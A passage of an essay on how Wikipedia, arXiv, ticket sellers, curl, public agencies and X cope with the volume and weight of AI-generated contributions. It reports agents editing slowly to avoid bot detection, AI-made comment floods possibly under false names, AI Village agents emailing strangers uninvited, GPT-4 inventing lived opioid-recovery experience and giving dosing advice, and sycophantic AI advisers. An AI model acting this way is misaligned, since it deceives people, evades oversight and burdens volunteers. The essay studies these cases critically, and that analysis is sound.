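Johansson defended the bot by saying that without it the articles would come mainly from young, white, male nerds and reflect their interests. Critics found the bot's articles short and empty. Both could be right, since a Cebuano speaker who looks up an obscure beetle may be glad of three sentences. But the number of articles in an edition used to be a rough guide to how many people were working on it, and on the Cebuano Wikipedia it is no longer much of a guide.

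Permission didn't last everywhere either. Johansson later explained that opinions had shifted among the Swedish editors, and the bot stopped creating articles there. By 2019 it had created 9.5 million articles, about a third of them in Swedish. Someone still has to maintain or delete the existing articles after a community withdraws permission.

### Agents that edit slowly

An agent can stay within speed limits simply by working slowly. Its operator can tell it to make one edit every two minutes, which is well under any limit meant for scripts and looks much like a person at work.

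This loophole is smaller than it looks. At 30 edits an hour, an agent that runs day and night makes 720 edits a day, while a devoted volunteer who edits for two hours makes 60. A daily cap would catch the difference, and so would anyone who noticed that the account was active around the clock. The operator could respond by limiting the agent's hours. But an agent that makes 60 edits a day burdens other editors no more than the volunteer does, at least in quantity, and if the edits are good, it is hard to say what a speed limit should have prevented. The problem returns only if the operator runs twelve such agents, which together make 720 edits a day. To catch that, Wikipedia would have to track which accounts share an operator, because timing the edits wouldn't help.

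Nor does Wikipedia rely on speed alone. Approval depends on whether the editing is automated, so a slow agent that starts work on articles without approval breaks the policy with its first edit. The difficulty is noticing it. The bot-like editing clause works without anyone knowing what is behind an account, but it is aimed at high-speed editing. The approval rule covers slow agents too, but only helps if somebody knows that the account is an agent. An operator who keeps an agent slow and doesn't declare it can therefore avoid both for quite a while. (TomWikiAssist, whose ban comes up again in a later section, at least had a name that gave a hint.)

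Limits on quantity help only when the quantity causes the harm. An agent that inserts one plausible but invented fact a day probably does more damage than a script that misplaces a thousand commas, because editors can find the commas and reverse them all at once.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a real piece of research in the right category. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at any time.

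arXiv's reasoning for the cap closely resembles Surden's account of latent barriers. Writing on arXiv's behalf, Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be "an easily discernible, practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain submitters well above it. With AI tools, nobody is sure where that limit now lies. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out what a reasonable pace is and improves its moderation tools.

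arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024, and 40,363 in September 2026. The submissions in that last month generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author in January, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop in May.

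The cap is the same whether or not a researcher uses AI. arXiv permits AI tools if authors disclose them, but it does not accept a tool as an author, and everyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it. So arXiv always has a person to count, unlike the forum with 50 agents.

The Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) found in the detailed rules that a rejected paper still uses up one of a submitter's two monthly places, because moderators have spent time on it, and that the allowance covers all categories together. Counting rejections means that submitters whose papers are rejected more often can post fewer. If nine in ten of a submitter's papers pass moderation, that submitter can expect to post 1.8 a month. If only two in ten pass, the figure is 0.4. Posting ten papers a month would take about six submitters at the first rate and 25 at the second.

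But submitters may be easy to find. The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, not to the co-authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Their combined limit is again *k* × *m*, with real people as the accounts, so a hundred scientists who may each submit two papers a month may submit 200 between them.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the same trick works for a paper mill, a business that turns out worthless papers in bulk. Avasthi expects the cap to constrain instead a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline, for which arXiv makes no exception. More broadly, Avasthi complains that volunteers' hours now determine how much science enters the record, at a time when researchers with AI tools can honestly get from a question to a result in days.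 Avasthi argues that machines should do more of the moderating, and that papers should go through quickly if they link their claims to data, code and a record of what the AI tools did.

Avasthi seems right about who bears the burden, but for most of these people it is light. The lab posts its third paper a few weeks late. The burden is much heavier for someone who finishes three good papers every month, because their backlog grows by one paper each month. Avasthi would prefer to cap only bad submitters, but someone would have to identify them, and arXiv is short of time for that. The proposal about data and code depends on a convincing trail of evidence being harder to fake than the paper itself. That is probably still true, but agents also write code and generate data. A simpler change would be to allow 24 papers a year instead of two a month. This cap would not affect the lab or the student,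 but a paper mill could submit all 24 in one week.

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September and another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have served its purpose, which was to stop a few submitters from taking most of the moderators' time. Judging that would require knowing how many papers each person sent before and after it took effect. But the October figure shows that a cap per person can't be relied on to hold down the total number of papers moderators have to handle, since about 21,000 people sending two papers each would be enough to produce that month's total.

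### Tickets and the BOTS Act

Ticket sellers have a harder version of the problem because seats are limited. An extra post makes a forum slightly worse for everyone, but a broker who buys a seat keeps a fan from buying it. In a hall with 10,000 seats and a limit of four per buyer, a broker with 500 accounts can take 2,000 seats, a fifth of the hall. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) describes brokers who buy large volumes of tickets the moment they go on sale and resell them at a higher price. The $11 billion is Shearer's estimate of how much this practice and the ticket platforms' excessive service charges together add to American ticket prices each year.

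The Better Online Ticket Sales Act (BOTS Act), which the US Congress passed in 2016, makes it an offence to get around a ticket seller's security measures, but does not ban bots as such. An agent that buys two tickets for Dana on her own account, through the ordinary checkout, has not bypassed any security measure. If the seller puts a test in front of the checkout to keep software out and the agent solves it, the agent might violate the Act even though Dana is well within the purchase limit.

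In July 2026 a Georgia broker, Elite Events and Tickets, agreed to pay $300,000 to settle a case brought under the Act by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency. *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) reports that the FTC alleged the firm regularly circumvented the controls on how many tickets it could acquire. Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims* describes the alleged method as "a fleet of intermediaries and proxies". A broker with enough helpers can therefore reach a large *m* without AI. The tickets in the case were worth millions of dollars. Even if they were worth only $2 million, the payment was 15% of their value, which a broker with good margins might regard as a cost of doing business.

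In its larger case, the FTC has joined seven states in suing a seller, Ticketmaster, and its parent company, Live Nation, over ticket prices, purchase limits and resale (Sanchez, 2026, *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing*). They claim that Ticketmaster enabled scalpers and profited from their illegal tactics, and in September a federal judge ruled that the company must face the claim (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation replied that the FTC was distorting the anti-bot law and punishing Ticketmaster for what other people had done (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). In late November, *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) still listed the suit among the cases the company faces in 2027.

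Whoever wins, the suit points to the seller's incentives, which the cap arithmetic leaves out. Brokers resell on Ticketmaster's own site, among others, and Shearer notes that the platforms charge a fee on each purchase. A seller that also runs a resale site can therefore earn twice on a ticket that a broker buys in breach of the limit. A cap depends on someone being willing as well as able to count operators, and the party that is able may not be willing.

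Purchase limits also don't address speed. If every fan sends an agent and every agent respects the limit, the tickets go to whoever has the fastest agent. The seller can remove the advantage of speed by holding a draw among everyone who registers during a week. But a draw favors whoever enters most often, so the seller still has to make sure that each person enters only once.

Shearer would remove the motive instead, and argues that reselling tickets above face value is already an unfair practice under federal consumer law. If brokers couldn't charge more than they paid, they would have little reason to run 500 accounts, and sellers would have much less need to count them. This works for tickets because brokers want to profit from resale. Someone who floods a forum or a council hearing usually wants attention or influence, and a price cap wouldn't remove that motive.

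## Duties to read, review and reply

arXiv capped submissions because its moderators have to look at every one. Many communities give the receiver of a message this kind of work. Wikipedia asks its editors to assume good faith in strangers, and many software projects undertake to look into every report of a security hole. A moderator who rejects a post may owe its author an explanation, and a public agency has to consider the comments people send about a proposed rule.

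These duties are bearable because few strangers write, and those who do have usually spent longer writing than the recipient will spend reading. Someone who spends a weekend writing a twelve-page report probably believes what is in it, so it seems fair for a volunteer to spend half an hour on it. An agent can produce twelve pages in a minute and send similar reports to forty other projects, so the volunteer can no longer infer much from a report's length.

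### When the sender never tires

Suppose a project's volunteers have a total of 40 hours a week and need 30 minutes to review a submission, so they can review 80 a week. People send in 60, which leaves the volunteers ten hours to spare. Then agents begin to send another 60, and the volunteers leave 40 submissions unread each week. After ten weeks the backlog is 400, and a new submission waits five weeks for an answer. If the volunteers pick submissions at random instead, they miss a third of them, including, on average, 20 of the 60 from people. To keep up, they would have to find another 20 hours a week, while the agents' operators could double their output with almost no extra work.

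This changes if the agents' submissions are mostly good, though the backlog doesn't get shorter. Someone has to act on each useful submission after reviewing it, which might take another hour. Suppose 15% of the submissions from people are useful. Without agents, the volunteers spend 30 hours reviewing and nine hours acting on the useful submissions, which just fits in the time they have. The table shows what happens each week when agents add 60 submissions and the volunteers choose which ones to review at random.

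| Who submits | Received | Handled | Useful ones handled | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 60 | 60 | 9 | 0 |
| People and agents, 5% of the agents' submissions useful | 120 | 67 | 7 | 53 |
| People and agents, 80% of the agents' submissions useful | 120 | 41 | 19 | 79 |

If the agents mostly send junk, the project gets less done than before and would do better to shut them out. If they mostly send good work, the project gets twice as much done and would lose that gain by shutting them out. However, the unread pile grows faster than it does with junk, because a useful submission takes three times as long to handle as a useless one. Nearly half of the unread submissions are then worth reading. In either case, the volunteers can't keep a promise to review everything.

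Volunteers who cared only about useful results, and could tell which submissions came from agents, would read the good agents' submissions first. They would get through about 31 a week, 25 of them useful, and would never reach the 60 from people. But a duty to review everything is usually also meant to bring in newcomers who may later become volunteers, and newcomers who never get an answer are unlikely to stay.

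### curl's bug bounty

The curl project went from the junk case to something like the good case within a few months. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project set up a bug bounty with HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports. Anyone could report a flaw, even under a pseudonym, and collect a reward if the maintainers confirmed it.

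Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, wrote that in 2025 the project was receiving three or four security reports a week, and that on average someone on its seven-person security team replied within the first hour. He wrote that each report occupied three or four of the team, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours. One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work, whether or not the flaw existed.

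Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that the team received twelve reports through HackerOne in one week that December and confirmed none of them. Even at 1.5 hours each, reviewing them would have taken 18 hours. In January the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

Stenberg had tried milder measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Finally, the project targeted the financial motive by ending payments for reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The maintainers still accepted reports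 and still had a duty to read them.

In March the junk mostly stopped, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. The change probably came from the tools rather than the end of the rewards. When a reader asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him that they saw the same trend.

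By late May curl was getting more than one report a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he spends almost all his working time on them and that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive. He was already working 50-hour weeks before the surge, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

People often advise the curl project to ignore anything made with AI. Stenberg answers that a real hole in curl endangers its users no matter who or what found it. The benefits are clear. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week* that in June the maintainers published a flaw that had been in curl since March 2001. The maintainers also can't simply dismiss reports of trivial vulnerabilities. curl assigns its own entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, but if it refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and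 somebody else will issue one.

### A month without reports

The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The organisers of the CVE programme warned that its rules required a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg told them that curl could ignore such reports anyway, and that in an emergency the body above curl in the programme could assign the entries. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that no emergency came up, existing customers noticed no difference, and his colleagues felt relief within days. They went back to reviewing new features and writing code they cared about.

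This is good evidence that volunteers need a rest, but weaker evidence that the duty to respond was unnecessary. Stenberg himself wrote in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived on 1 July, nobody would have read it for 33 days.

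Since 26 October, reporters have had to file flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg calls the change part of a "survival strategy". It gives attackers a slightly longer head start and doesn't reduce the work per report, but it may spread that work among more people. More than 90% of submissions in recent years turned out to be below high severity. The team still promises to keep the rest confidential, because secrecy matters most for serious flaws.

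In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service curl had joined voluntarily, sent the project an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Thus 41 of the 45 claims identified real problems, a higher share than in the table's good case. But users had never run into many of these problems, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He was considering leaving the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

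"Mostly good" needs a narrower meaning than "mostly correct", because a correct report about something that will never happen can take as much work to process as one about a real danger. curl has responded by raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so that the maintainers can treat more reports as ordinary bugs and skip the formal advisory.

Stenberg also asks reporters to do more of the work. He wants a short first paragraph written by a human, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a proposed fix. The script saves the team time, but it is no longer evidence that the sender made an effort, since an AI tool can write one after a prompt or two. The human paragraph takes more effort because someone has to understand the flaw to write it. Requiring it would also exclude an agent working alone, if the agent is honest about who wrote the paragraph.

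### Comments on a proposed rule

US federal agencies can't stop reviewing submissions for a month, because they must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. In practice, this takes less work than it sounds, because agencies respond to arguments rather than to individual letters. If 5,000 people send the same form letter, the agency can answer them all with one response.

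AI makes it easy to send 5,000 different letters with the same argument. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Southern California, was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy. The district usually received only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Its board rejected the plan seven to five.

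Reading 20,000 letters at two minutes each takes 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of one employee's time. CiviClick advertises AI assistance for writing custom letters in place of repetitive ones. A custom letter takes more of the agency's time, because someone must read it to learn that it adds nothing new.

The district's security staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written their comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, but three denials justify a proper check. Environmental and health advocates have since pressed state and local officials to investigate, according to SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

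Nobody has established how CiviClick used AI in the campaign, or that an AI agent decided anything, although Planning Magazine presented the case as one of AI agents diluting communities' voices. The company's chief executive described a laborious effort to reach more than half a million people, and someone could put a false name on a letter without AI. The emails may not have decided the vote either, although insiders at the agency thought they almost certainly influenced it. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, about 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against it, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

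Still, the case shows that comments serve two separate purposes. They bring arguments to the agency's attention, and they show how many people care. For the first purpose, an agency could have a language model group the letters by argument, have staff check a sample, and then answer each argument once. Custom letters would then take about as little work as form letters. This wouldn't show how many people care, because grouping 20,000 letters into six arguments doesn't reveal whether 20,000 people or one consultant sent them. To learn that, the district has to confirm the senders, for example by emailing each of them a link.

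### Thank-you notes nobody asked for

A message can also be a burden when it takes only seconds to read. In AI Village, the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. On 22 December 2025 the goal became "Do random acts of kindness!", and the agents had to get confirmation that each act was appreciated. By the end of that day, one agent running Claude Opus had sent eleven thank-you emails to software developers, and another running Claude Haiku had sent twenty-four, according to an AI Digest timeline that a language model summarised and that may contain errors.

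AI Village's agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, by its own account, which It's FOSS quotes in *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received one on Christmas Day and replied in public with an obscenity. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, both well-known programmers, also complained. The programmer Simon Willison traced Pike's email to AI Village and also found an agent thanking the staff of The Carpentries, an educational charity.

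People value a letter of thanks because somebody thought of them and took the trouble to write, and they feel they ought to be gracious in return. But a program had picked Pike as a suitable recipient, and no person had thought of him. This may explain the anger, since reading one thank-you note takes too little time to cause it. The agents also had to confirm that each act was appreciated, which made matters worse by giving them a reason to seek replies from people who owed them nothing.

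Gizmodo reported that Adam Binksmith, AI Village's co-creator, acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to learn how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, but a weak one for running it on people who hadn't volunteered. After the complaints, the agents turned to a prototype in which people could opt in to receiving kindness. It would be odd to require people to ask before sending each other thank-you letters, but the rule suits an agent that can write hundreds of them in a few days.

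### Arguments that never end

The duty to explain a rejection stays small because most people give up. Suppose each explanation takes a moderator ten minutes to write, and the sender objects to each one with probability *q*, which calls for another explanation. The moderator will write 1/(1 − *q*) explanations on average. Each rejection then takes about 13 minutes if *q* is 0.2 and 100 minutes if *q* is 0.9. An agent told by its operator to keep going until the moderator accepts its post has a *q* of 1, so the exchange never ends.

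curl's new public process has this weakness in a mild form. When the maintainers decide that a report isn't a vulnerability, they will reassess it if someone objects with a reasonable and convincing argument. A language model can produce reasonable-sounding arguments indefinitely, and the maintainers have to read each one to find out whether it is convincing. A limit of one explanation and one appeal would fix this at little cost to people, few of whom want a third round.

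However, persistence by software doesn't always indicate conflict. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits in 13 languages during the encyclopedia's first ten years. On the English edition, bots each undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the decade, compared with an average of three times for human editors undoing each other. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years, and the researchers described this as conflict.

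R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker (2017) disagreed in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the count and then looked at what the bots had been doing. They found that the work was overwhelmingly routine and even cooperative. For example, if editors rename an article, a bot updates the redirects that lead readers to it from other titles. If the editors later restore the old name, another bot changes the redirects back. In the data, the second bot appears to be undoing the first one's edit, but both bots are following the editors' decisions.

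Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument, because a count of reversals can't show whether anyone disagreed. Moderators should be similarly careful before they conclude that two agents that keep changing the same page are fighting. But the bots they studied mostly did narrow, fixed tasks, and no person had to answer them each time. An agent that argues with a volunteer about every reversal takes up the volunteer's time, even if it is polite and sincere.

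### Wikipedia's shortcuts

Wikipedia's editors have reduced their duties to contributors who submit machine-generated articles without reviewing them. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but in August 2025 the editors allowed administrators to skip it when an article was clearly machine-generated and the submitter hadn't reviewed it. One reviewer had complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another said the false references took experienced editors an enormous amount of time to clean up, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

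heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that one ground for speedy deletion is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". Anyone who leaves that sentence in has not proofread the article. In effect, editors owe a careful reading only to someone who has already read their own submission carefully. This seems fair, and the rule rarely catches a careful person. But it catches only careless operators, since an agent that checks its own draft will remove the sentence.

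The second step, presumptive removal, is based on the editor's history. Editors largely banned AI-written article text in March 2026, as Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), but someone still had to deal with text already in the encyclopedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of a person's contributions without reviewing each one. If that person is the only significant contributor to an article, editors may propose the article for deletion. An administrator can then delete it after five days if nobody removes the notice and the case meets the guideline's conditions.

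Removing a contributor's text has two main conditions. First, the contributor must have been blocked for AI use, have become inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate. Second, the contributions must match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text, but they take responsibility for it and must check all of it against its sources.

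The guideline thus moves the work from the person who doubts the text to the person who wants to keep it. If someone added 200 AI-written passages and each took 30 minutes to check, a full review would take 100 hours. Undoing them all might take an afternoon, but if 80% of them were sound, Wikipedia would lose 160 sound passages to remove 40 bad ones, unless somebody rescued them. That might still be the right choice while volunteers are scarce, but it is harder to defend as AI tools improve.

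### People mistaken for machines

Any such shortcut will sometimes affect people who wrote every word themselves. Wikipedia's policy states that some editors write like language models and that sanctions should require more evidence than style. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that volunteers nevertheless point to em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's house style uses them.

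Even fairly accurate reviewers would wrongly flag many articles as AI-written, because most contributors are human. Suppose 20 of 200 new articles are AI-written, and reviewers catch 18 of them but also flag 5% of the 180 that people wrote. They would then flag 27 articles, nine of them written by people. A third of their accusations would be false, even though they judged 95% of the human-written articles correctly.

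Presumptive removal has better safeguards than a reviewer's hunch, since it requires a history or a public discussion. But one of its grounds is that the contributor has become inactive, which the guideline defines as five or fewer edits to articles in the past 30 days. Someone who edits only occasionally may not see the notice within five days. They can still ask for the article back, if they know the procedure exists and have time to recheck every source.

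The same mistake also harms a person more than an agent. An operator whose agent loses an article can have it write another within minutes. A newcomer who spent three evenings on an article about a local bridge may well never write another if the first is deleted as machine-made. An agency that throws out a suspicious batch of comments can also shut out real people. Two of the five people who answered the air district had really written to it, and they would lose their say along with whoever invented the other comments.

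## The weight people give to what an AI says

Community rules mostly leave readers to decide how much to believe a post that moderators have allowed. Invitations such as "share your experience" and "opinions are welcome" are safe because readers treat each member's view as one opinion among many, so a member who is wrong does little damage.

Suppose Dana asks a home-repair forum whether to replace her old boiler. Nine members tell her to repair it and a tenth tells her to replace it. If she weighs the replies equally, the tenth counts for 10%. If the tenth comes from an AI and she gives it as much weight as the other nine together, it counts for half, even though it is only one post and breaks no rule. But if she ignores anything a machine wrote, she misses the AI's advice even when it is right.

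Counting replies also misleads Dana if three of the ten come from agents built on the same model. Those agents will tend to make the same mistakes, so their three replies may amount to little more than one independent opinion.

### Deference and distrust

Psychologists have found both *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it clearly outperforms human judgment, and *algorithm appreciation*, a tendency to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Appreciation can turn into over-reliance, where people follow a machine against their own better judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which sets out these definitions, adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

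Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* provides recent evidence that people over-rely on AI. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly varied whether it gave the right answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people got about 46% of the puzzles right unaided, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

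On those figures, access to the chatbot raises people's scores as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time, so consulting it was reasonable. But people checked its advice worryingly little. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time.

Shaw and Nave compared a chatbot with no help, so it is unclear whether people would have deferred just as readily to a confident stranger. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included human advisers. Some of its 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the rest served as advisers. Before deciding, people chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than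 the human advisers, a large difference. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average AI adviser would rank above about 82% of the human ones. Yet people gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People can therefore say they trust an AI and still not act differently. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the extra trust is harmless. When the advisers suggested a donation, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so donations would have been about the same even if people had given the AI far more weight. The AI also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, which limited how much it could change people's decisions.

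*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured weight more directly, though with only 69 people. Participants made a forecast, received advice and then revised their forecast. When the advice came from both a company's AI system and a personal AI assistant, participants gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first forecast and the rest to the two AI recommendations combined, which is what weighting all three equally would give. This result alone doesn't show whether advice from two humans would have received less weight.

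An operator's choice of model also affects some of the conclusions readers reach. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that two general-purpose models could give materially different advice from identical information, and that much of the difference carried over into people's decisions even when they followed neither model fully.

### Which reaction to expect

Two large reviews suggest that people's attitudes to machines depend on context. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personal tailoring. Otherwise they prefer a person. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a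 slight average aversion (0.21 standard deviations) that varied a great deal with context.

On a forum, this means Dana may give an AI too much weight when she asks which valve fits her boiler and too little when she asks how to tell her landlord about it. A site-wide warning against trusting AI would lower her trust in both threads. The first condition is also likely to change faster than the second, because models keep getting better at factual questions. Many of the older studies tested programs far less capable than current agents, so their average result is a poor guide to how forum readers will react now.

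### Experience that nobody had

Readers in a support group weigh a reply partly by what its author has been through. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) tested AI replies against the norms of five Reddit communities where people discuss recovery from opioid use.

The researchers began with the communities' 42 written rules and kept those about giving support in text. To find unwritten norms, they took 50 posts, compared the highest-scored and lowest-scored comment under each, and worked out why members might have preferred one to the other. They added further norms from 61 academic articles. They then drew requests for help from 17,341 posts written before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-4 reply to them. Another model, Llama 3, judged whether the replies met each norm, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments against human ones.

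About 85% of the replies avoided overloading the reader with information, and 94% respected anonymity. But 35% broke the norm against directive advice, for example by recommending specific doses. Only 5% cited a source, and about 40% didn't match what the person had asked for.

The most troubling finding is that 30% of the replies offered lived experience, which these communities value and the scoring counted as conformity. GPT-4 has never taken opioids, so it made the experience up, as in "I have been through the process of quitting subs" (Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence). A member might well take a dose recommendation more seriously after reading that. Here an AI participant does harm by following the rule, because the rule's unstated assumption is that people who share an experience actually had it.

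An amended rule could bar AI participants from claiming any experience or qualification of their own. An agent could still pass on its user's experience, as the nurse's agent did when it read the nurse's statement to the council, provided it made clear whose experience it was. The norm against directive advice needs no such change, because neither a person nor a program should set the dose for a stranger they haven't examined.

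Mittal and colleagues generated the replies without posting them, so they measured what GPT-4 wrote, not how much members believed it. They also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old. Newer models may invent fewer histories and cite more sources, but at least one of GPT-4's faults has a recent parallel. The study's clinical experts found GPT-4 too ready to agree with people who wanted to stop their medication, and ChatGPT-5.5 was similarly agreeable in the donation chats, where much less was at stake.

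### Asking Grok to settle it

Users on X often ask an AI to judge whether a post is true. Anyone can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, and ask "is this true?", and the answer appears publicly in the thread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied such requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity in *@Grok Is This True?*. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a later count by the same researchers of 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025.

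But few bystanders see the verdicts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, 17.8% of which asked for verification. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, and 77% of users asked Grok only once. Grok mostly informs the person who asked, usually within three minutes.

Grok's accuracy is hard to state because professional fact-checkers disagree too. On 188 posts, Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok is about as good as a second fact-checker, but a one-word verdict doesn't show how often fact-checkers disagree. Grok and Perplexity also gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so someone who loses an argument when one of them is consulted might win it by consulting the other.

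Readers give weight to what an AI says, but how much depends partly on whose AI they think it is. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to put their questions to Grok, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

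A forum could deal with this without a special rule for AI by requiring anyone who cites an authority in a dispute to produce the evidence behind it. Many of Grok's verdicts would not meet that requirement as they stand. In early 2026, Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% mentioned unspecified reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

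### One test for human and AI notes

X also runs the closest thing to a large trial of applying the same rule to people and AI. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes. This follows a design from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

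The score is not a simple majority. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm treats each one roughly as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

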